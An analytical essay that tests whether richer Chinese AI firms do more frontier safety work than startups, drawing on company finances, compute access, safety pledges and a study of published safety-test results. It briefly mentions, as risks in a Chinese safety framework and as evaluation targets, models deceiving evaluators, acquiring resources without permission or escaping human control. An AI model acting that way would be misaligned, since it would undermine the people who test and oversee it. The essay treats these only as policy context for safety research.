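# Do richer Chinese AI companies do more safety work? Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu compared with Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu

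## The claim that money limits safety work, and what it predicts

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models but publish very little about the worst harm those models could do. A common explanation is that they would do more safety work if they had more resources. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, or working out how to keep it under control, takes money, specialists and compute (the computing power needed to train, run and test a model), and Chinese developers have less of these than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

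China offers a way to check this claim, because some of its AI developers are much richer than others. Four are giants, meaning firms whose other businesses can pay for AI development. Alibaba runs online shopping and cloud computing businesses and makes the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs Doubao, an assistant with 172 million monthly users by December 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business, and makes the Hunyuan models. Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models. Its chief executive argued for keeping models closed until competition pushed the firm to open them in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

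Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are startups that depend on AI revenue and outside investors. Moonshot, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax found much of its audience abroad through companion and role-play apps such as Talkie, and AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* puts its users at more than 212 million. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, fits neither group. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Asia Society's field notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

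### Two things called safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Graylin and colleagues note that in Chinese AI debates it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to catastrophe. A company can therefore truthfully claim a large safety effort and have done almost nothing about severe risks, so any comparison of firms has to separate work on severe risks from other safety work.

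Content safety means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits and free of ordinary harmful material. Chinese law requires it. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the filing includes a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories, and evidence that the model can handle a long series of sensitive questions. A typical test is to ask the model what happened at Tiananmen in 1989 and check that it declines to explain. Regulators also check that the model doesn't refuse normal queries.

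Frontier safety work means research, testing and safeguards aimed at severe risks from the most capable models. It includes alignment, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. It also includes dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could escape human control or give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. For example, the British government's AI safety institute planned to test whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Such tests are separate from checks for offensive answers.

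Some work falls between regulatory compliance and frontier safety. Many Chinese chatbots use a classifier, a second program that reads the model's answers and blocks those it recognises as forbidden. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast behind *Nathan Goes to China*, saw this happen in several Chinese apps in July 2026. An answer began to appear, then vanished and was replaced by a refusal. Suppose such a classifier blocks answers about both Taiwan and making nerve gas. The company probably built it for the regulator, but it can also keep a would-be poisoner from getting instructions. A fair rule is to count it as frontier safety work only if the developer has tested the weapons filtering separately, for example by measuring how many dangerous requests get through when users try to trick it. Without such a rule, the giants would score well simply because they run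 huge consumer platforms and have filtered content for years.

The classifier also protects only the company's own service. All seven firms have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, modify and run without the classifier. Labenz found Chinese contacts fairly relaxed about this because they thought models with trillions of parameters need powerful hardware and will mostly reach people through other companies' services. A more cautious developer can choose a staged release, giving the model first to selected users or through a controlled service, and more widely only after checks. This requires little extra spending on salaries or chips, but it takes time and loses customers, which may matter more to a firm competing for attention.

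### The argument, premise by premise

The economic-constraint hypothesis holds that Chinese developers do little frontier safety work because they lack the money or computing power for it. It has four parts: safety work requires money, staff and compute; firms that run short of these cut safety first; Chinese firms do run short; and they therefore do little safety work. Some of these parts are better supported than others.

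Whether money limits safety work depends partly on how much the work costs. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, as Singer and colleagues report, but it serves a whole country, and a single developer's bill could be far smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run dangerous-capability tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for OpenAI to replicate their work. That is at most a thousandth of a training bill of $25 billion or more for a future flagship model. These are one blogger's rough estimates, and people at AI labs told him that personnel and added complexity are the heavier burdens. Still, the estimates make it hard to believe that the price of testing alone deters a very rich company.

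For a small company, safety testing can be expensive relative to revenue but still add little to losses. Zhipu took in 191 million yuan (roughly $27 million) in the first half of 2025 and lost 2.36 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global. Six months of a $25 million-a-year testing programme would have used nearly half of that revenue but increased the loss by only about 4 percent. Zhipu's investors were already covering losses on that scale, so the company could have found the money if it or they had wanted to. The cost of alignment research is harder to estimate because the research has no natural end and competes for the same researchers and chips as work on the next model.

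The claim that AI companies cut safety work first when resources are short rests mainly on testimony. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, several people told Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the Asia Society contributors, that resource-constrained labs are more likely to cut corners, and that if Washington really cared about safety it would let China have more computing power. Graylin and colleagues do not name the speakers, and they report the remark as a general tendency, without an example of a lab that dropped a test because it lacked chips. The argument also deserves some discount because it favors giving more chips to the people making it, and relief from American export controls and blacklists was the request that Chinese contacts pressed hardest at the conference. The claim may still be true, because safety testing brings in no revenue and customers can't easily tell when a firm has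 skipped it, and firms usually cut that kind of spending early.

There is better evidence for the shortage itself, at least for compute. Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a panel in Beijing in January 2026 that American compute may be 10 to 100 times Chinese compute. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into the next generation of models, while meeting delivery requirements already takes up most of Alibaba's. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) reports that peers at Tencent and Zhipu hold similar views. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Lin was talking about research in general and did not mention safety research, though the shortage plausibly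 limits that too.

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese users pay for AI video but hardly at all for text or general assistants, so companies earn little from their models in China. This hurts a company with nothing else to sell much more than one with a profitable shopping site or games division, which is why the two kinds of company are worth comparing.

The public record supports the conclusion that firms do little safety work. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, went through 857 models from nine Chinese developers and could match only 31 to a published safety-test result. SemiAnalysis counted safety disclosures, meaning specific, published test results tied to a named model. A company that tests privately and publishes nothing scores zero, so the measure reflects openness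 as well as effort.

The same conference notes contain a serious alternative to the economic explanation. Graylin and colleagues write that the leading Chinese labs mostly see safety as something the rules require of them, not as a research goal of its own, and that they worry little about losing control of AI. If that is right, more money would lead to very little additional safety work, because a company that wants only to satisfy the regulator will stop once it has done so, however rich it is. The regulator's requirements mostly concern content. China's latest AI safety framework lists the risk that models will deceive their evaluators or acquire resources without permission, but according to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

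However, Labenz met senior leaders of one big Chinese technology company, whom he does not name, who insisted that they do care about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They have an AI agent compile a daily report on the American safety debate. His impression was that big established firms are more inclined to do safety work than the startups, which are mostly racing to catch up. On The Cognitive Revolution, he guessed that the big firms can better afford safety work, have more to lose, or have more mature institutions, but said he could not settle on one reason. Only the first guess matches the hypothesis that money limits safety work.

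ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main bottleneck for Chinese AI safety is "not ideological but material", but it is about independent groups. These groups have almost no donors because Chinese charity law steers private giving towards approved causes and a separate law restricts foreign funding. Their lack of donors does little to explain why a company with its own income, such as Alibaba, does or doesn't test its models.

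### Three versions of the claim

People who say that Chinese labs can't afford safety work may mean any of three things, and each leads to a different prediction.

The *cash version* is about totals. A richer firm has more to spend on everything, including safety, so the giants should employ more safety researchers, write more papers and run more tests than the startups. This version is the easiest to confirm and therefore the least informative. If a giant spends 100 on AI, a startup spends 10, and each puts 1 percent into safety, the giant does ten times as much safety work even though both care about it equally. The same would happen with patents.

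The *share version* predicts that the giants devote a larger fraction of their effort to safety, because a company that has paid for its necessities can turn to things it could do without. In economists' terms, frontier safety work would be a luxury good for AI companies, meaning that spending on it rises faster than income. This version is closest to what people seem to mean when they say that poor labs cut corners. Testing it requires a denominator, such as all AI staff, all research papers or all model releases, and each has its faults. For example, a firm that releases dozens of small variants of one model will look careless about safety if every variant counts as a release.

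Some safety work, such as running a given set of weapons questions, costs about the same whether a company has 300 employees or 100,000. If every company did only that minimum, they would all do the same amount of safety work, but it would make up a larger share of the startups' work.

In the *compute version* of the claim, the limit is chips. American export controls apply to the whole country, so on this account every Chinese developer is short of computing power and uses what it has to train and serve its models, and having more money makes little difference. Lin's complaint fits this version best, because it came from one of the richest companies in the comparison. A popular product can even make the shortage worse, since chips used to answer users are unavailable for safety experiments. By the end of 2025, Doubao was processing over 50 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models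 read and write) a day, according to Caixin Global.

But a lack of money is hard to separate from a lack of compute. Graylin and colleagues say that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips that the labs reach through partners abroad. If firms can rent compute in Southeast Asia, those with cash have a way around the shortage, and the claim that compute limits safety work is partly a claim that money does.

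### What a comparison inside China holds still

Most writing on this subject compares Chinese labs with American ones. That comparison can't isolate the effect of money, because American developers also differ in nearly everything else, including their regulators, their access to chips, and the nearby nonprofit safety organisations that train their researchers and criticise their releases. Safety grades don't closely follow wealth among Western companies either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, which is well funded. The top grade went to Anthropic, which would count as a startup under the definition above because it has no larger business, such as shopping or games, behind it, though it has far more money than the three Chinese startups.

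Within China, several of these differences shrink. All seven firms answer to the same internet regulator and file the same kind of paperwork. ChinaTalk points out that a student startup faces the same requirements as Alibaba, and found vendors offering to prepare a filing for between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), which is a nuisance for students but a trivial expense for any of the seven. So there is no reason to expect richer firms to do more basic content safety work, and if money matters, it should show in the frontier safety work that no rule requires. All seven also face the same American export controls, and giants and startups alike still depend on Nvidia chips, judging by the job advertisements behind Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. The firms also recruit from the same labour market, where ChinaTalk observes that graduates worried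 about AI risk have few places to build a career working on it.

The companies are only roughly alike in each of these respects. Chip access varies. The Asia Society notes mention an allegation that Moonshot has used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, while Zhipu has trained a version of one recent model on Huawei's chips. The giants can outbid the startups for scarce researchers. Baidu and ByteDance already sell safety-testing services to other companies, often as an extension of older cybersecurity products, so they already have trained staff. The giants are also older, larger, closer to officials and more exposed to scandal, any of which might lead them to do more safety work for reasons that have little to do with money.

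Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on pursuing human-level AI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. A startup that raises money is a useful second test of the claim, because its funding changes while its history and habits stay roughly the same.

| Version | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
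| Cash | The giants do more frontier safety work in total: more tests, papers and staff | The startups match or outdo the giants in total |
| Share | The giants also put a larger fraction of their staff, papers or releases into it | Equal fractions, or larger ones at the startups |
| Compute | Little difference between the groups; both do the cheap work and skimp on work that needs many chips | A clear gap that follows wealth and not chip access, or firms that neglect the cheap work too |

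The compute row needs its second clause because there would also be little difference between rich and poor firms if none of them cared about safety. Work that needs little or no compute can distinguish these two explanations. Publishing a safety policy or test results takes no compute, and testing a finished model on a few hundred weapons questions takes very little, whereas large alignment experiments or long trials of autonomous agents can take a great deal. A developer that lacks only compute should already have done the less demanding work.

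## Which firms are rich, and since when

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu earn far more than the three startups, but by autumn 2026 none of the startups was short of cash. Moonshot and MiniMax each had more than $1 billion at the end of 2025, and Zhipu raised about $4 billion in July 2026. Dividing the developers into rich and poor is therefore much more accurate for the models of 2025 than for the newest ones.

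### The latest accounts

Alibaba has the largest known reserves. Alibaba (2026) reports 487.9 billion yuan ($72.8 billion) in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September 2026. Its profit for July to September was 64.4 billion yuan, or 19.9 billion without investment gains and some other items. Capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and servers, rose 60 percent in a year to 50.5 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Including this, Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in during the quarter.

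Tencent's position has changed even faster. According to 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), Tencent Holdings' results filing, in September 2025 the company had 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than it owed. A year later, its debt exceeded its cash by 13.7 billion yuan. Quarterly capital spending rose from 13.0 billion to 81.4 billion yuan over the same year. Tencent still made 63.6 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, so it is hardly in trouble, but its spare cash has gone into AI.

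Baidu is by far the weakest of the four giants. Baidu (2026) reports that online advertising revenue fell 22 percent in a year and research spending fell 7 percent, to 4.8 billion yuan for the quarter. Net profit was only 1.4 billion yuan, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Baidu can still draw on savings from earlier years, and 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) puts its cash and investments at 276.6 billion yuan.

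ByteDance is a private company, so its figures come from journalists citing unnamed people. Huang puts its profit at $42 billion for 2025 and $20 billion for the first half of 2026 in the Wall Street Journal report *TikTok parent's revenue grows as AI spending pressures profits*. The Information had earlier reported the same half-year figure in *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, citing three people who knew the results. ByteDance was considering capital spending of as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026* (2026).

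The startups are much smaller. Zhipu had revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026 and lost about twice that, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). MiniMax (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for the same six months, and The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* puts its loss at $358 million. Moonshot, which is private, had sales running at $300 million a year in June, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Its most recent known cash balance was over $1.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to a letter by its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, described in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*.

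The table gives the figures in billions of US dollars, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The periods differ because some firms report quarterly and others every six months. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Firm and period | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Cash | Research and development | Capital spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Jul–Sep 2026 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 72.8 | – | 7.5 | Alibaba; The Straits Times |
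| Tencent, Jul–Sep 2026 | 30.9 | 9.5 | −2.0 (after subtracting debts) | 4.8 | 12.1 | 腾讯控股 |
| Baidu, Jul–Sep 2026 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 41.3 (with investments) | 0.7 | – | Baidu; 第一财经; 凤凰网 |
| ByteDance, Jan–Jun 2026 (press reports) | 120 | 20 | – | – | Up to 70 under consideration for all of 2026 | Huang; The Straits Times |
| Zhipu, Jan–Jun 2026 | 0.14 | −0.31 | – | 0.32 | – | The Standard |
| MiniMax, Jan–Jun 2026 | 0.12 | −0.36 | 1.3 | 0.30 | – | MiniMax; The Standard |
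| Moonshot, June 2026 (press reports) | 0.3 a year | – | Over 1.4 at end of 2025 | – | – | The Straits Times; The Decoder |

Tencent's research figure, 32.4 billion yuan, is the difference between the general and administrative costs it reports with research (44.1 billion) and without it (11.7 billion).

Research spending also covers different things at different firms. MiniMax rents computing power to train its models and counts the rent as a research cost. In the Chinese version of its half-year results, MiniMax (2026) attributes a 139 percent rise in research spending mainly to those cloud bills. A giant that buys its own servers records the purchase as capital spending and charges it as a cost only gradually, so its research figure understates what it is spending on AI. But the giants' research budgets also pay for work unrelated to language models, such as Baidu's driverless taxis.

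### When the startups stopped being poor

A loss-making company is not cash-strapped if it already has enough money to cover two years of losses. This test is rough, but it gives a usable date for when each startup stopped being cash-strapped.

MiniMax had already passed it before listing. The company had $1.05 billion on 31 December 2025, and its adjusted loss for the year, which leaves out items such as pay in shares, was $250.9 million, according to its annual results, MiniMax (2026). At that rate, the money would have lasted about four years. The Hong Kong listing in January 2026 raised another HK$4.82 billion (about $610 million). Losses then grew quickly, and the $1.32 billion MiniMax had in June would have lasted a little over two years at the new rate. In July it raised a further HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) by selling shares and bonds. It has therefore been wrong to call MiniMax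 "cash-strapped" since at least December 2025.

Moonshot probably became rich at the same time, but its losses are not public, so the test can't be applied exactly. Its $500 million funding round at the end of 2025 left it with the $1.4 billion that Yang described, and an insider said this was why it was in no hurry to list. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* lists a further $700 million early in 2026, at a valuation of $10 billion, and about $2 billion in the spring, at more than $20 billion. The rounds Verdict lists total $3.2 billion, but iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts the total for those six months at $3.9 billion, so the list may be incomplete. After the Kimi K3 model appeared in July, Moonshot raised another $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had sought. It was soon looking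 for more, ahead of a possible Hong Kong listing.

Zhipu took longer to become rich. Its January 2026 listing raised about HK$4.17 billion (roughly $530 million), according to *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço da corrida* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Zhipu lost $310 million in the next six months, so the listing covered less than a year of losses at that rate. In July it issued $4 billion of new shares in under 24 hours, Exame reports, which would cover more than six years. A September report, 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), mentions a recent $5 billion issue of Zhipu shares and convertible bonds. The two reports may describe overlapping deals, and the lower figure is safer. July 2026 is therefore the latest plausible date for Zhipu, though it could be earlier if the company had large savings left from before its listing.

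If Zhipu published little safety testing for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, tight money could still be part of the reason. That explanation is weak for Kimi K3, because Moonshot had been well funded for more than half a year when K3 came out. Even so, safety habits may take longer to change than a company's finances, and a company that has just raised money for chips may feel obliged to spend it on chips.

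The startups can also raise money more easily than you might expect from their losses. According to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, about 60 percent below their June peak but still more than ten times the listing price. A company with such a share price can raise a lot of cash by selling a small stake, but only while investors stay enthusiastic.

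### Four things "rich" can mean

The parent company's cash is the easiest measure to find, and the giants have far more of it. Alibaba's reserves are about 55 times what MiniMax had in June. The giants are also raising outside money. Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August 2026, and ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion bank loan. They differ from the smaller firms in how cheaply they can borrow. ByteDance's loan opened at 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and lenders offered more than it took.

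A safety researcher's prospects depend more directly on the budget of the team that builds the models, which is much harder to find out. Tencent comes closest to publishing it. Its adjusted operating profit for July to September 2026 was 68.1 billion yuan, and would have been 83.3 billion without its new AI products, which include the Hy (Hunyuan) models, the Yuanbao assistant and the WorkBuddy agent. Tencent therefore lost about 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) on these products in three months, while Zhipu's entire loss over six months was 2.07 billion yuan. Part of Tencent's loss presumably came from serving users and promoting the products, but even a modest fraction of it would be far more than Zhipu has.

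Baidu spends about four and a half times as much on research as Zhipu, but that budget covers driverless cars, a search engine and a video-streaming business as well as the Ernie models. Its model team may therefore be no better funded than Zhipu's or Moonshot's. Finding little frontier safety work at Baidu would be weaker evidence against the economic-constraint hypothesis than finding little at Tencent or ByteDance.

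Hardly any of these companies makes a profit on its AI models. Alibaba's cloud division had an adjusted profit margin of 14.5 percent, and Baidu's finance chief said that its AI cloud business was contributing more to profit. But cloud businesses rent out computers, and a company can make money renting chips while losing it on its own models, as Tencent seems to be doing. AI spending has also pushed down ByteDance's profit margin, which fell from 26 percent in 2023 to about 16.7 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the September report by 凤凰网. AI has yet to pay for itself at either the giants or the startups, so it is too early to tell whether Chinese developers will take up safety once it does.

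The fourth measure is access to compute, which the giants are buying on a scale that no startup can match. *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus 69.1 billion yuan for the quarter. Without advance payments for compute it would have been plus 16.9 billion, which implies that those payments came to about 86 billion yuan. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance had already raised its 2026 capital spending plan by at least 25% in May and set aside a larger share for Chinese chips. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own AI chips, which gives them some protection from American export controls.

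The startups have to find compute where they can. According to *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, Zhipu says limited computing resources and high running costs are holding back its shift to cloud services, and admits that shortages at busy times have made its service worse. Zhipu said it tested its cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on Chinese-made chips. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and Moonshot had not responded to questions about it.

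The giants' shortage of compute seems to be partly a result of how they choose to use it. Tencent told shareholders that it had assigned more of its compute to selling access to models and renting out GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Baidu's revenue from renting GPUs almost tripled in a year. A company that rents out chips could keep a few for safety experiments by giving up some rental income. Lin Junyang's complaint that deliveries use up Alibaba's compute fits this explanation, because Alibaba has chosen to put customers first. The compute version of the hypothesis is therefore partly a claim about the giants' priorities. It is more convincing for Zhipu, which struggles to serve the customers it already has.

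### Price cuts and who pays for them

Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices to win customers in the summer of 2026, according to The Standard's report on Zhipu. Zhipu raised the price of its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models) by 83 percent in the first quarter, and Exame reports that use of the API still rose by 400 percent. So a startup with a model that people want has some power over its prices.

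Low prices reduce the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Zhipu's margin on its API rose from slightly below zero in the first half of 2025 to 24.6 percent a year later. Its overall margin fell from 50 to 26.4 percent, mostly because the API, which is less profitable than installing models on customers' own machines, grew to 86.5 percent of revenue. MiniMax's margin was 17.9 percent. Zhipu's gross profit in the first half of 2026 covered about 12 percent of its research spending, and MiniMax's about 7 percent. Investors paid for the rest, including whatever the two companies spent on safety.

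Sales are growing fast enough that this could change. By the end of August, Zhipu's cloud platform was earning $1.6 billion a year (that month's revenue multiplied by twelve). By that measure, August alone brought in nearly as much as the whole first half.

Tencent's other businesses made more than five times what its new AI products lost, so it can sell AI below cost for years and treat the loss as an investment in WeChat and its cloud. Bloomberg's analysts think Zhipu and MiniMax lack the resources to compete with Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, according to 联合早报's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026). Competing with these richer firms gives a startup a commercial reason to hurry, even when it has plenty of money in the bank. This is a different problem from being unable to afford a safety team, and raising another billion dollars may not solve it.

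### The giants own parts of the startups

Alibaba and Tencent, which had already invested in Moonshot, joined its round at the end of 2025. Both are also shareholders in MiniMax, according to 世界新聞網's *AI獨角獸MiniMax赴港上市 招股書曝光營運數據*. So some of the money that made these startups rich came from two of the larger companies in this comparison, which gain if Moonshot and MiniMax do well. The investors in Moonshot's spring round also included China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and the venture arm of Meituan, a food-delivery firm.

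These holdings make the two groups less independent than they look. A large shareholder could press a startup to be more cautious or to ship faster, and the startup might then resemble its backer for reasons unrelated to its own wealth. Still, Moonshot and MiniMax build their own models and release them under their own names, so it makes sense to count their tests and papers separately from those of Alibaba and Tencent.

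### What 1 percent of research spending would buy

Suppose each firm spent 1 percent of its research spending on hiring frontier safety researchers. Assume that each researcher costs $300,000 a year, including bonuses and overheads, which is a round number chosen for the example, and that the firm's research spending continues for a full year at its latest quarterly or half-yearly rate.

The table also relies on guesses about research spending at Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. For Alibaba and ByteDance it uses 5 percent of revenue, which is deliberately low compared with the roughly 16 percent that Tencent and Baidu each spend. For Moonshot it uses about the same amount as MiniMax and Zhipu spend.

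| Firm | Research spending per year | 1 percent | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | $19.3 billion | $193 million | About 640 |
| ByteDance (guess) | $12 billion | $120 million | About 400 |
| Alibaba (guess) | $8.1 billion | $81 million | About 270 |
| Baidu | $2.9 billion | $29 million | About 96 |
| Zhipu | $0.64 billion | $6.4 million | About 21 |
| MiniMax | $0.59 billion | $5.9 million | About 20 |
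| Moonshot (guess) | $0.6 billion | $6 million | About 20 |

If researchers cost twice as much, the numbers in the last column would halve. The calculation also leaves out compute costs, and a team that spent half its budget on experiments would be half the size.

Even so, 20 people would be a lot for a company like MiniMax. It had 385 employees in September 2025, about 285 of them in research and development. Because renting computers takes up so much of its research budget, 1 percent of that budget would pay for about 7 percent of its research staff. $6 million is slightly more than Astral Codex Ten's guess at METR's annual budget. One percent of current research spending would pay for a small but serious testing team at a startup, and for one of the largest AI safety groups anywhere at Tencent.

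## Safety promises and published test results

Promises should depend less on money than any other part of safety work, because signing a pledge is free and a few employees can write the policy that goes with it. If the large companies still promise more than the startups, or keep their promises better, cost is probably not the reason.

### What the companies promised

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge about severe risks. They mainly promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous and what to do about it. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives the deadline as February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not sign at the summit, although any of them could have paid for the work more easily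 than Zhipu.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, each early framework set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or to automate AI research. Developers promised to test whether their models were getting close to a threshold and, if so, to tighten security and limit how people could use them.

A framework takes little work to write, but following it can be burdensome because the company commits itself to testing its models and perhaps delaying some of them. Developers also usually promise to protect a dangerous model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, which means little if they plan to let anyone download them, as Chinese developers often do. This can't rule out having a framework, though, since Meta has published one and has also released open-weight models.

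China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body, drew up safety commitments in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they largely mirror what companies elsewhere have promised. They let Chinese firms make a similar pledge without joining an international one.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has outside experts grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2026 edition, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek earned a little credit for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference." None of the three had published a safety framework. The index did not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or MiniMax, so it doesn't show whether the giants as a group promised more than the startups. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an undated post on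 the forum LessWrong, claims that every leading AI developer in China does worse than xAI on both safety and openness, but the index scored Zhipu and Alibaba slightly above xAI overall.

By June 2026, when the index stopped collecting evidence, Zhipu's framework was 16 months late. Zhipu also seems to have promised a plan for existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that by December 2025 the company had indicated it was developing one. Six months later, the reviewers still gave it an F for existential safety. They complained that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek simply deferred to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity."

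A lack of money probably doesn't explain the missing frameworks. Zhipu's finances were tight when its framework was due, so it had some reason to avoid expensive commitments. But Alibaba wasn't short of money, and it hasn't published a framework either.

### What 857 releases show

SemiAnalysis's October 2026 study is the broadest check on what Chinese developers publish. It covers all seven companies in this comparison, plus DeepSeek and another Chinese startup, StepFun, from 2021 to 15 September 2026.

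According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date, its licence, and whether people could download its weights. They then searched model cards (documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

A result counted if it included a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A general statement that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but it gives no test results there for a particular model.

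Press accounts of the study give the figures in the table, apart from the 6 and the 13, which come from subtraction.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosure at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety disclosure after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Safety disclosure, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| In neither the 31 with a disclosure nor the 813 without | 13 | 1.5% |
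| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 may be borderline cases, such as releases with a vague claim about testing or a result that the researchers couldn't tie to one version. This is a guess, but even if all 13 had adequate disclosures, the total would rise only from 3.6 percent to 5.1 percent.

The delays make the results less useful. According to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian cybersecurity site, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A test published after launch can still help customers and researchers, but it can't help outsiders judge whether the company should have released the model. Delay matters even more for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies already downloaded. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it promised the full weights by 4 November, according to Willison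 (2026), a programmer who follows new models on his blog. A safety result published 42 days after that launch would come a month after the promised date for the weights.

Few of the disclosures concern severe risks. SecurityLab reports that of the nine documents available at launch, four dealt with behavioural safety, meaning how a model responds to users, and only three covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. SemiAnalysis also counted tests for toxicity and privacy, so much of the 3.6 percent could be content safety work. A company could therefore improve its score without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

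SecurityLab calls reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the most noticeable gap, because 93 percent of them had no published test results. The figure for all releases was slightly worse, at 94.9 percent. Developers seem to take about as much care with reasoning models as with their other models, even though reasoning models are improving fastest.

These figures don't rule out private testing, as Baptista notes in the Reuters report *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. The LessWrong post mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't talk about it. If that is true, the cost of testing can't explain DeepSeek's silence.

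Test results can also appear outside a company's own documents. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026. The academy would then issue certificates and publicise the results. If a company relied on such a certificate, a search of its model cards could find no safety results even though its models had been tested.

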